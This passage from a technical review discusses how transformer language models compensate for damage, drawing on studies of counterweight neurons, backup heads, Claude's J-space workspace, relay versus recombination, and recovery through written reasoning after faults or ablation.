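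Rushing and Nanda also traced erasure to individual neurons. These neurons subtract less from a logit once the head they oppose is removed, an effect called anti-erasure. In the last MLP of Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of a removed head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

A layer can contain such neurons even if it supports the right answer overall. In Pythia-160M, the last MLP nearly always raised the correct token's logit, but its most helpful neuron after the removal was typically one that had been lowering that logit. Measuring whole layers would hide this. These neurons don't fully explain the recovery. Rushing and Nanda suspect that roughly 40% of the neurons in the layer change slightly, in both directions, and that most of these changes cancel out.

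Because repair was so uneven from token to token, they concluded that it was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

### Changing the signal by degrees

Ahmad and colleagues disagree, arguing that deletion makes self-repair look messier than it is because it gives only two states of the model to compare and doesn't let the experimenter control the size of the change. They instead vary the size with a dose, λ, which is 1 when the altered part has its normal activity, 0 when it carries no information about the answer, and −1 when it has the activity that belongs to the opposite answer.

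Ahmad and colleagues gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements, one true and one false, such as one naming an athlete's real sport and one naming a wrong sport. The model had to continue with "True" or "False". In each model, they found a core of one or two neurons that strongly supported the right answer. Reversing the core's signal cut the models' preference for the right answer by 53–57%, which they describe as more than half of the total effect. But reversing every signal would cut the preference by 200%, because the model would then favor the wrong answer just as strongly. By that standard, the core carries only about a quarter of the information.

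They then measured how other parts responded, using units that they call directions. A direction can be a neuron, one output channel of an attention head, or a fixed combination of channels or neurons. The procedure had three steps:

1. Set the core to a chosen dose.
2. Replace the direction's activity with the value it has on the partner statement, after altering the core in the same way there.
3. Record how far the right answer's lead falls.

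This fall is the direction's contribution, *E*. It is positive if the direction supports the right answer and negative if it opposes it. Ahmad and colleagues found that it roughly follows a straight line:

*E*(λ) = own + γλ.

"Own" is the contribution at λ = 0, where the core carries no information about the answer, so this part must come from elsewhere in the network. The slope, γ, is how much the contribution depends on the core's signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction a relay if γ is positive, meaning it passes the signal on, and a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning its contribution rises as the core weakens.

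Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. These were 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Seven of the remaining 13 had slopes close to zero, and the other six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

The table shows one prominent counterweight from each model, averaged over true and false statements. The middle column comes from the fitted line, and the other columns come from measurements.

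| Model | Intact (λ = 1) | Signal gone (λ = 0) | Signal reversed (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −0.05 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −1.07 | −0.22 | +0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −2.87 | −1.79 | −0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.76 | −0.39 | +0.04 |

When the core's signal is removed, all four neurons still oppose the right answer, but less strongly. Qwen's neuron still opposes it when the signal is fully reversed, and starts to support it only when the core pushes even harder for the wrong answer. So these neurons seem to push against the core in whichever direction it pushes. Removing the core's signal would not make such a neuron look like a backup, but a crude deletion that reverses the signal could.

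On average, all four models still preferred the right answer with the core reversed. In Gemma, the counterweight was by then helping to support that answer. When Ahmad and colleagues also swapped the counterweight's activity, the right answer's remaining lead on true statements fell from 1.55 to 1.08. In Qwen, the same test raised the lead from 1.12 to 1.50 because the counterweight was still working against the right answer. Other parts of the model must have kept Qwen's answer right.

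#### How well the straight line holds up

Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line using doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model (out-of-sample *R*²). Each direction needed separate "own" values for true and false statements. With a single value for both, the predictions for Mistral were worse than guessing each direction's average.

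This test is fairly easy because the new doses lie between the old ones, so any smooth curve would do reasonably well. A curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's error, so the response bends slightly, but allowing for the bend barely changes the slopes. Outside the normal range, when the core pushes harder for the wrong answer than it would on a real statement, most responses level off, and only ten of the 68 directions stay on their lines. Zeroing a component can put it well outside that range, so the law can't predict the results of many ordinary deletions.

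The weights provide better evidence that the responses exist before any damage. Ahmad and colleagues compared what the core writes to the stream with what each direction reads from it. Directions with closer matches had steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. But the match doesn't predict whether a direction is a counterweight or a relay, and it correlates about as strongly with the size of the direction's contribution in the intact model as with the slope.

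All four models showed the same effect before they were trained to follow instructions, so that training didn't create it either. Qwen recovered 22–27% of the lost signal before the training, compared with 9–10% after it.

Rescaling explains very little here. It multiplies every contribution by a positive number, so by itself it can't turn an opposing contribution into a supporting one. In the three directions that Ahmad and colleagues checked, it accounted for at most 4.5% of the change. This doesn't contradict the 30% that Rushing and Nanda estimated, because swapping in activity from another statement doesn't necessarily shrink the stream as a deletion does. Ahmad and colleagues state that their limit doesn't apply to deletions.

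How Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions is a bigger concern. They looked for directions that raise or lower the logits of words such as "true", "fake" and "illusion". A part that compensates without directly changing those logits would not be in the sample. We can therefore infer little about the rest of the network, or about other tasks, from the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays.

### Compensators that affect one another

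GPT-2 small provides a partial check, because other researchers had already chosen the task and the heads. Ahmad and colleagues altered two of the three name movers and measured ten heads in later layers. The strongest response came from head 10.7, a copy-suppression head, whose slope of −0.89 was seven times as steep as the next. The five backup heads with reliable slopes ranged from −0.02 to −0.13, and two other backups showed no clear response. Removing the two name movers' signal would raise head 10.7's contribution by 0.89 and those of the five backups by about 0.31 in total.

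Head 11.10, the other head that opposes the right name, didn't fit the line at first because its contribution fell and then rose as the dose changed. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that it was responding to the name movers mostly through head 10.7, so they experimentally controlled head 10.7 as well. Head 11.10's response then became almost linear, with a slope nearly four times as steep, because head 10.7, which also compensates, was no longer masking most of it.

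Redundancy among the original parts can also hide a network's ability to compensate. Gemma has two core neurons, and 12 directions opposed the right answer in the intact model. When Ahmad and colleagues altered either core neuron alone at a dose of −3, three of the 12 directions switched to supporting the right answer. When they altered both together, ten did. An experimenter who removes only one of two similar parts may conclude that little in the network can compensate, because the other part is still supplying the signal.

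### Are backups recruited or released?

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that deletion releases an existing response rather than recruiting a new one. A fixed response can look exactly like a dormant backup switching on, even though the two ideas seem contradictory. The table compares three hypothetical components.

| Component | λ = 1 (intact) | 0.5 | 0 (signal gone) | −0.5 | −1 (signal reversed) |
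|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure counterweight (own = 0, γ = −1) | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Graded backup (own = 1, γ = −1) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Switch that turns on below λ = 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Comparing only the intact network with one where the signal is gone cannot distinguish the graded backup from the switch, because both go from 0 to 1. The graded backup looks dormant in the intact network because its support for the answer exactly cancels its opposition to the core. The same fixed response produces both the 0 and the 1, so nothing has to detect a failure.

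Testing intermediate doses can distinguish the graded backup from the switch. When half the signal is gone, the graded backup contributes 0.5 and the switch contributes nothing. A straight line fitted to the switch at doses of 1, 0 and −1 would predict 0.42 at λ = 0.5, where the true value is 0, an error of 42% of the switch's range. The typical error for the 81 real directions was 9%, which is good evidence against sharp switches in most of them.

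The fits are weaker evidence about any single statement, because they use averages over roughly 500 pairs of statements per model. If a component switched on at a different dose for each statement, its average response could still rise in a nearly straight line. Ruling this out would require plotting the response separately for each statement.

Part of the dispute is about words. Ahmad and colleagues call anything with a negative slope a counterweight, so their term covers both the pure counterweight and the graded backup. Only the graded backup supports the answer when the signal is gone. The two have the same slope, so only the "own" value distinguishes them.

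The four neurons in the earlier table are close to pure counterweights, though their own values are negative. A neuron in layer 24 of Mistral is close to a graded backup, with an own value of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093. Its average contribution is almost zero in the intact model, about 0.10 when the core's signal is removed and about 0.19 when the signal is reversed. These contributions are small compared with the drop of about 3.3 in the right answer's lead when Mistral's core is reversed.

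The backup heads in GPT-2 small also look more like graded backups than pure counterweights. As a group, they already supported the right name in the intact model, and Gong and colleagues found that their importance grew steadily as the name movers weakened. So Ahmad and colleagues are probably right that these heads don't switch on in response to damage. But the heads still count as backups, because they add more support than they did in the intact model rather than merely ceasing to oppose the answer.

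### Does any of this require general problem-solving?

None of these mechanisms, whether rescaling, a counterweight or a graded backup, requires general processing. Rescaling is a division, and a counterweight only has to respond to one signal. A graded backup has to either do the same narrow job as the missing part, such as copying a name, or get the same answer from another source.

Copy suppression is general in the sense that it works on most tokens. McDougall and colleagues analyzed head 10.7's weights and found that, for 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten that the head suppresses most. But the head always applies the same operation, which can make the model less likely to repeat a word but can't determine the right one.

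The neurons that Rushing and Nanda studied don't look like a shared repair system either. For each of the tokens on which Pythia-160M recovered most from losing a particular head, they listed the ten neurons that contributed most to the recovery. No neuron appeared on more than 16% of these lists. This is only weak evidence against general processing, because a general process might also use different neurons for different content.

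Rushing and Nanda discuss one broader explanation, called iterative inference, in which each layer makes a small correction to the prediction already in the stream and several heads can do the same job. For instance, the stream might contain a sign that the next word should be a name. The first suitable head copies the name and adds a sign that this is done, so later heads do less. If that head is missing, the stream still shows that a name is needed, and a later head copies it.

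Some of their evidence fits this well. In more varied text, GPT-2 small's backup heads sometimes copy names even when nothing is damaged. They also begin to copy names when given the version of the stream that the name movers normally read. In GPT-2 medium, adding one head's output, multiplied by three, to that head's input made it contribute less, as if its job had already been done.

Rushing and Nanda noticed that heads with very basic jobs, such as attending to the previous token, don't seem to be repaired at all. Computations that depend on several steps in order would also be hard to repeat in every layer. Even where iterative inference is right, it describes several components with the same skill, which is closer to redundancy than to solving the problem in a new way.

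The least understood case is still the attention layer that grew stronger in *The Hydra Effect*. Its experiments didn't identify which heads in that layer were responsible, what they responded to, or whether the same heads would compensate in other contexts. Heads that compensated across unrelated tasks would be good candidates for general processing, but the study couldn't test this because every prompt called for a fact about a named subject.

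## Is there a general-purpose channel that could take over?

Large language models seem to have a general-purpose channel, a small set of directions in the residual stream that makes an idea available to many parts of the model. When researchers damage this channel, models lose much of their ability to reason in several steps but can still do a lot of routine work. These results don't show that the channel would take over if a specialised part failed.

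The idea of such a channel comes from global workspace theory, an account of consciousness that Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. In this theory, the brain contains many specialised processors, such as those that recognise faces or keep us upright, which work at the same time and largely in isolation. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace, which broadcasts it to all the processors so that they can work together on an unfamiliar task. The workspace can hold very little at once, so pieces of information compete to enter it. "Conscious" here means only that a person can report the information, reason with it and act on it, which leaves open whether it feels like anything.

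A network organised like this might recover without spare parts. If one processor failed, the others could perhaps combine their information through the workspace to compute the missing result. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for a workspace in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Words the model could say

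People can put conscious information into words, so Gurnee and colleagues searched for directions in the residual stream that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. They call their method the Jacobian lens:

1. Run the model on a piece of text and choose a layer and a token position.
2. Work out how much each number in the last layer's stream would change per unit of change in each number at the chosen layer. Do this for the chosen position and every later one. The resulting table of rates is a Jacobian.
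3. Average these tables over all positions and over 1,000 pieces of text.
4. To read the stream on a new prompt, multiply it by the average table and then score every token as the model normally would.

In symbols,

*J* = average of ∂*h*_final(*t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*),

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*Jh*)),

where *h* is the stream at the chosen layer, *t* is the chosen position and *t*′ is the same position or a later one. "Norm" is the rescaling step, *W* holds the model's stored vector for each token, and softmax turns scores into probabilities.

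The averaging matters because a direction can raise the score of "spider" in one text for reasons specific to that text. A direction that still raises it after averaging makes the model more likely to output "spider" in general.

The lens gives a ranked list of words for each layer and position. In one test, Claude had to copy a sentence about an old painting while computing 3² − 2 internally. Partway through the word "crookedly", the list included "nine" at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones.

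An older method, the logit lens, reads the middle layers as if they were the last one. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face site, compares it with the Jacobian lens on an open model, Gemma 3 4B, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24 of the model's 34 layers. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. So such readings aren't unique to Claude, although this comparison didn't test whether Gemma uses the information they reveal. The website Neuronpedia has published lenses for dozens of other open models.

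Every token in the vocabulary has its own lens direction. There are more of these directions than there are numbers in the stream, so some mixture of them could reproduce almost any stream. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as everything that can be made by adding together positive amounts of a few directions, usually no more than 25. After subtracting what random directions would explain, the J-space explains at most 10% of the variation in the stream. It has no neurons of its own, because its directions run through the same units that carry everything else.

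The J-space seems to work as a shared channel only between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model's layers. Before that, the lens gives mostly noise, either because the early layers contain nothing the model could report or because the method can't read them. In the last few layers, the lens mainly shows the next token.

### Swapping one idea for another

A word could appear in the lens without affecting the answer. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged two words in the stream and let the model continue. If *V* holds the lens directions for the two words, and *c* holds the amounts of each in the stream, the new stream is

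*h*_new = *h* + *V*(*c*_swapped − *c*).

For example, suppose the stream contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 units of "ant" (invented numbers). After the swap, it contains 0.5 units of "spider" and 3 units of "ant", and the rest of the stream stays the same.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that needed an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

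The channel can also hold plans. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Claude completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the stream, Claude wrote about "morning light" instead. The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, so Claude had been using the planned rhyme to choose its earlier words.

The "spider" direction might already contain some of the answer "8", in which case swapping it would change the answer without the model having to work out how many legs an ant has. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by swapping the intermediate ideas and the final answers at different depths. The intermediate swaps took effect about 17% earlier in the model, which suggests the model was still using "spider" to find the answer.

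They also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the stream. For 90 prompts, they found each intermediate idea's direction without the lens, by averaging activity over other prompts that implied the same idea, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part typically carried only 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the outside part. When they swapped the outside part while holding the relevant J-space contents at their original values, the rate fell to 6%, so most of the outside part's influence had come from later layers writing the new idea into the J-space.

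A general-purpose channel should also let different processes use the same idea. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. In a wider test with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. *J-Space* sensibly treats these results as evidence that the model reuses the same idea for different purposes, but not that the idea fully controls the answers.

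Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the number words. Larger numbers can appear in the J-space. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers of Opus 4.5, and in patching experiments the answer depended on the same layers.

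### Spanish in, Spanish out

Claude can do some tasks using information that it doesn't take from the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a Spanish passage that didn't name its language, followed by one of several tasks. They replaced "Spanish" with "French" at the question's tokens.

| Task | Usual answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in this language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
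| Give the country's currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it had a French sentence inserted) | Yes | Yes |

The pattern held across eight passages. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, but it affected only the direct questions and the inferences. The model apparently has another way to keep writing in the right language. The result doesn't show that this other way is independent of the J-space throughout the model, because the swap left the passage's tokens unchanged, and later tokens can still attend to them.

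A test on line lengths showed that a model can move information into the J-space when a task requires it there. A model has to track the number of characters in each line to continue a passage with line breaks in the right places. While Claude did this, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When Claude was asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and it answered 46. The same swap changed that answer to 65.

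Numbers appeared even more often when Claude had to give the first letter of the line length. Claude never had to write the number itself, but the swap changed its answer from F to S. A routine process can therefore use information that hasn't entered the J-space, and the same information can become available for other purposes when someone asks for it.

### Removing the channel's contents

Gurnee and colleagues removed the contents of the J-space from Sonnet 4.5 to find out which abilities depend on it. At each token position, they deleted the ten most active lens directions from the stream across a band of layers, and they widened the band to make the ablation heavier. They kept the directions for any word among the intact model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would affect the model's reasoning more than its choice of the next word.

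They tried this on fourteen tasks and compared the damaged model with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

| Result of ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost no loss, even with heavy ablation | Multiple-choice knowledge questions; finding the odd one out; picking an answer out of a passage; judging sentiment; judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| Well below the intact Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a cipher; completing analogies; summarising; answering trivia questions; reasoning in several steps; translating; writing sonnets |
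| Better if the model writes out its steps | School mathematics problems, in two versions: answered directly, and answered after written steps |

Heavy ablation reduced accuracy to near zero on the multi-step questions, such as the one about the spider's legs, but harmed ordinary text prediction much less. When the predictions did change, the damaged model usually still wrote a plausible continuation but missed something it would have had to infer, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a plant's name.

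The mathematics result is probably the most useful for understanding recovery. Both versions used the same problems, so the difference must come from how the model answered them. Gurnee and colleagues think written steps store the intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. This seems likely, because the model can read its own text at later positions.

The division between the other tasks is harder to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks that survived as shallow and the ones that suffered as requiring the model to infer or recall something and build on it. But most of the surviving tasks also let the model choose from a few options or copy from a text, whereas the others usually require it to produce its own words. For example, performance held up on multiple-choice knowledge questions but not on trivia questions. The lens finds words that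 the model may output later, so deleting them could damage writing as well as reasoning, even when the most likely next tokens are spared.

Gurnee and colleagues say they can't yet predict which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest that a model uses the J-space when it has to pass an intermediate result to whichever process the context calls for, and bypasses it when the computation is routine. *J-Space* adds that stronger ablations, or ablations in later layers, can make a model's writing incoherent, so the division between the two kinds of computation isn't absolute.

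### Would it rescue a specialised part?

These experiments damage the general channel and find that routine processing survives. Gurnee and colleagues didn't test the reverse, which is whether the channel can make up for a specialised part that fails. They also say they have no evidence that the processing outside the J-space consists of encapsulated modules. It could be a large amount of overlapping computation with no separate parts for the channel to replace. They didn't test how the J-space relates to neurons that specialise in one domain, such as those that Han and colleagues found.

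The line-length test is the closest thing to a takeover, because information from a routine process became available for a new purpose. But that information entered the J-space because the prompt required it. In a recovering model, a failure would have to trigger the entry, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know what causes information to enter the J-space.

Even if a fault could trigger this, the channel would still need a result to carry. Claude can report that a line has 46 characters because some part of it keeps count. If that part were destroyed, the J-space would have no count to pass on, and some other process would have to work it out from scratch. So a general channel isn't enough to give a model general processing, though it makes it easier, because a process that can calculate the missing result can share it with every part that needs it.

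The clearest sign of compensation in these experiments is the rest of the model supplying the channel with information, rather than the channel taking over for a failed part. When the researchers changed an idea only outside the J-space, later layers sometimes wrote the new version into the J-space. This suggests that a model could use information stored elsewhere to refill the channel after damage. It might also be why ablating wider bands of layers did more harm, since fewer layers remained where the contents could return.

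The J-space also can't help within a single forward pass if a part fails in the last few layers, because it doesn't extend that far. If a part fails earlier, the layers after it might be able to use the J-space.

The channel also has limited capacity. As Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of those it had read appeared in the lens at any point, and only one or two at any single layer. Claude could hold almost all of an 80-word list of related words, but that was because it represented their shared category, including words it hadn't read yet. It also had trouble with multi-step arithmetic while holding another idea in mind. So if the channel took over a lost part's job, other reasoning might get worse.

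The channel also depends on specialised parts. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers that were best at passing J-space contents between token positions. They added an idea such as "lightning" to the stream while Claude read a message, then asked whether it had noticed an inserted thought. Claude normally named the idea in 54% of trials, but in only 9% when those heads were removed. Removing random heads did not lower this rate. In ordinary text, removing the selected heads changed Claude's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. Losing a small share of attention heads could therefore disable much of the channel without being obvious in everyday use.

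### How much is it like a workspace in the brain?

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the modern version of global workspace theory, in which neurons with long connections broadcast information. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they call the discovery of the J-space a landmark in consciousness research. They are especially impressed that it emerged in training without being built in by the designers. They had discussed drafts with the Anthropic team, and some of their objections led to new experiments.

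One objection was about how information enters the workspace. In people, a faint image tends to become conscious suddenly or not at all, which neuroscientists call ignition. The first draft of the Anthropic paper didn't show ignition in Claude. Gurnee and colleagues then gave Claude sentences in which one word was a blend of two country names. In early layers, the stream changed smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the layers, where the J-space becomes active, it usually settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache accept that this points towards ignition but say ignition hasn't yet been fully demonstrated.

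They also thought a capacity of 25 ideas was too high, since estimates of human working memory are usually three or four items. The list experiment mostly resolves this objection, because several of the 25 words often describe the same idea.

Their remaining reservations are about structural differences. They expect the brain's workspace to have its own type of neuron, whereas the J-space shares its units with everything else. The brain's workspace also keeps its contents active through feedback loops. A transformer has no loops within a forward pass, although later layers can continue the work of earlier ones, and the model can use its earlier output as input. For recovery, the lack of loops matters more than the shared units. A brain might send a problem back to an earlier processor for another attempt, but a transformer can do this only by starting another pass.

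Dehaene and Naccache write that training produces a distinction between encapsulated modules and a global workspace. This goes further than the evidence, because the experiments support the claim about the workspace much better than the claim about modules.

In a further test, Claude read a passage that implied France without naming it, and then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier layers of the J-space barely affected its ability to name the country, but when it had to name a different one, it wrongly answered "France" about five times as often. The early part of the channel therefore seems to help the model suppress an obvious response. This is relevant to recovery because a model that has lost its usual method may have to resist a wrong answer as well as find the right one.

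In the other test, the first word of a sequence determined the last, with a varying number of unrelated words in between. For example, a sequence that began with "violin" always ended with "river". Preliminary results suggest that removing the J-space impairs prediction of the last word when the gap is long, but not when the two words are adjacent.

### Passing on an answer or working it out

A workspace can be essential to a task without working as the theory describes. He and Wu (2026) distinguish relay from recombination in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* In relay, one module computes the whole answer and sends it through the workspace, and the receiving module passes it on. In recombination, the receiving module combines the message with information it already has to produce an answer that the message didn't contain. Removing the workspace causes failure in both cases, so ablation can't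 distinguish them.

A workspace that only relays answers can't make up for the loss of the module that produces them. With recombination, the receiver's knowledge can at least contribute to an answer that no other module has worked out.

He and Wu built a small language model with 6.9 million parameters, whose four modules can communicate only through a workspace. One module reads records of who is holding each object, and another reads records of where each person is. Answering the question "Where is the football?" requires both kinds of record.

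In one input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In a second input, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. He and Wu ran the model on the first input but replaced the message from the module that knows who holds what with its message from the second. The answer should then be

- "room" if the receiving module ignores the message;
- "kitchen" if the message contains the second input's finished answer and the module relays it;
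- "hospital" if the message identifies Bill and the module looks him up in its own records.

The third answer is a hybrid, because it is not correct for either input. The model gave the hybrid answer in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% when the researchers left the message alone. It relayed the other input's answer in 1.0% of cases and kept its original answer in 0.7%. To check that the test can detect relay, He and Wu also ran it on networks they had built to relay or to recombine. The test identified the right method in all 4,096 cases.

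To test how the message changes the answer, they kept the new message in place and reset only the receiving module's search of its own records to what it had been before. The original answer returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. The message therefore works like a search term that makes the module look up Bill instead of Jeff.

#### The same workspace, used differently

How a network uses its workspace depends on its training and on what other routes it has. He and Wu trained two models that differed only in their data. In both, the sending module could read all the records, so it could have worked out the answer alone. For one model, they made the receiving module's records useless by scrambling them during training. That model learned to relay, while the other learned to recombine. Both were almost perfect at the task but failed without the workspace.

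The table compares four kinds of model. The results for the main models and the two-route models come from questions that need two facts, like the one about the football.

| Model | Workspace switched off | Message replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | Accuracy falls by 69–78 points | Hybrid answer in 97% of cases |
| Trained to relay | Fails | Other input's answer in 511 of 512 cases |
| One module reads all the records | 2,017 of 2,048 answers still right | None of 2,048 answers changes |
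| Two routes between the modules | 22 and 6 of 512 answers lost (two models) | 76 and 134 answers become hybrids |

With the workspace off, the main models answered only 21–27% of two-fact questions correctly, although the best possible guesses from one module's own records would have been right 46–53% of the time. So the modules didn't fall back on their own records, probably because they had never had to work alone in training.

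He and Wu gave the modules in their two-route models a second way to communicate, and switched the workspace off for half of the training examples, so the models learned to work without it. Removing the workspace after training made very few of their answers wrong, and an ablation study alone would suggest that it hardly mattered. But replacing a message in the workspace turned 76 answers into hybrids in one model and 134 in the other, whereas adding random noise of the same size produced only three and two. So the models were using the workspace even though they could manage without it.

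This is a clear case of a second route taking over for a lost workspace, so it isn't evidence that a workspace can take over for a lost specialist. It also shows that switching off part of a network during training can help the network tolerate losing that part, as Wang and colleagues guessed about dropout.

#### Applying this to the J-space

The two-route models cast some doubt on what the fourteen-task ablation shows. Claude can still judge sentiment without its J-space, but it might normally use the J-space and have another route that works well enough when the J-space is missing. The Spanish test is better evidence that a task bypasses the J-space, because it put false information there instead of only removing what was there. If Claude had been using that information to choose which language to write in, it should have written some French.

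The country swaps already provide some evidence of recombination. The same "China" direction led the model to answer Beijing, Chinese or Asia, depending on the question. A direction that encoded one fixed answer couldn't produce all three, so later parts of the model must be combining the idea of China with the question and with stored information about the country.

He and Wu also tried their test on an ordinary pretrained transformer, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model wrote a name and later looked it up in a table of codes. Replacing the internal representation of the name raised the number of hybrid answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. In this case they knew in advance where the message would be. They suggest next testing workspace-like representations in large models, such as the J-space.

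## Can a damaged network recover by working in steps or by retraining?

Damaged language models can often do better when they write out intermediate steps, and retraining can restore a lost ability quickly, though both are slower than self-repair within one forward pass. Success by either route doesn't show that the damaged part works again, because written steps may let the model work without it, and retraining may shift its function to other parts.

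### What a written step adds

Within a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so layer 5 can't use an intermediate result computed in layer 20. Once the model writes the result down, all its layers can use it in later passes. Writing out steps therefore gives the model more computation and a place to store results, which is probably why it helped Claude with mathematics after the J-space ablation.

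Small steps may also be easier for a damaged network. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, damaged eight language models in seven ways, such as adding noise to the weights or silencing neurons. In all 20 combinations of model and damage they could check, each extra number in a sum made it easier for damage to disrupt the model's addition. So a damaged model that can't add four numbers at once might still be able to add them one at a time.

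But each extra step gives the model another chance to go wrong. Suppose a damaged model gets half of its direct answers right (the numbers here are invented). If it instead writes three steps, gets each one right 90% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will reach the right answer 73% of the time. If it gets each step right only 75% of the time, this falls to 42%, which is worse than answering directly.

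Writing more can be costly even when it involves no extra reasoning. Wang and Bagci estimate the share of an ability that survives damage as

share left = e^(−*nh*),

where *h* is the strength of the damage and *n* is the fragility of a task in a particular answer format. Under random damage, *n* was typically 1.5 times as large for writing an answer as for choosing it from a list, and 8 times as large for writing the answer twice. By this formula, damage that leaves 90% of the ability to choose leaves about 85% of the ability to write the answer once and 43% of the ability to write it twice. Most of the failures in writing the answer twice were failures of layout, and 79% of those still contained the right answer. Strict marking can therefore make a damaged model's written work look worse than it is.

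### Random faults, with and without written steps

Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, compared direct answers with written reasoning on school mathematics problems. They imitated hardware faults in two 7-billion-parameter models by flipping one or two of the bits (0s and 1s) that encode a number. A computational fault changed one number in the network's activity while the model produced one token. A memory fault changed one weight, which stayed changed until the model finished its answer.

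To get direct answers, the researchers told the models to output only the final number. They divided each model's accuracy with faults by its accuracy without them, so a score of 1 means no loss of accuracy. When the models wrote out their steps, the score was about 1 under computational faults and about 0.9 under memory faults, while direct answers scored lower.

Sun and colleagues argue that a model can sometimes recover from a wrong token in its reasoning but has no later chance to recover from a fault in its final answer. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison for computational faults is uneven. When the models wrote out their reasoning, Sun and colleagues injected these faults only into the reasoning. The comparison for memory faults is fairer because the altered weight also affected the final answer.

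Some faults may also do no harm because they occur in text that doesn't matter. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) points out that this may happen when a model can generate up to 512 tokens for a short task. A long answer could then look robust even though the model never recovered from the fault.

Sun and colleagues also report that faults reduce performance more on tasks that require complex reasoning. This finding compares different tasks, so it need not contradict their result for written steps. Wang and Bagci note that written reasoning held up better than direct answers on the same problems.

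Heavier damage is harder to recover from. When Wang and Bagci pruned models by deleting many of their weights, multi-step written reasoning became more fragile relative to other tasks. This may be because pruning can damage every step and every attempt to correct one, while a single fault leaves most steps unharmed.

### Removing parts that researchers have identified

To test whether written steps make up for the loss of a specialised part, researchers would need to remove a part known to serve one kind of problem, rather than cause random faults, and then compare direct answers with written reasoning on the same problems. Several studies come close to this design.

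*Thought Anchors* (2025) removed "receiver heads", which focus on a few important earlier sentences, from a reasoning model with 1,920 attention heads. Removing 128 made no significant difference to accuracy on mathematics problems, and removing 256 made only a small one. Removing 512 reduced accuracy to 28%, while removing 512 random heads reduced it to 37%. Written reasoning can therefore survive a fair amount of damage, but these heads help produce that reasoning.

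*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) removed heads from two models as they did counting tasks with and without written reasoning. The two sets of results can't be compared directly, because the models were scored on finding the next item when they used reasoning and on the final count when they didn't. The intact models also got only 13–29% of the counts right without reasoning, so removing heads could not lower their accuracy much.

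The closest match is the work of Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, mathematics word problems with and without a prompt to write out its steps. They then copied the activity of attention heads from the written reasoning into the direct run, at the point just after "The answer is". They measured the effect as

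recovery = (*M*_patched − *M*_direct) / (*M*_steps − *M*_direct),

where *M* is the right answer's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. Copying one head did little, but copying many heads together made the direct run behave more like the run with written steps. Activity from a different problem had a weaker effect, and random activity didn't help.

Dura and colleagues then set these heads to zero and tested the model with and without written steps. The model gave fewer right answers. It also had trouble producing numbers and separating the worked example in its prompt from the problem it had to solve, so the heads seem to support several basic jobs. Dura and colleagues chose heads that carry information from written steps, so removing them may block the way written steps would help.

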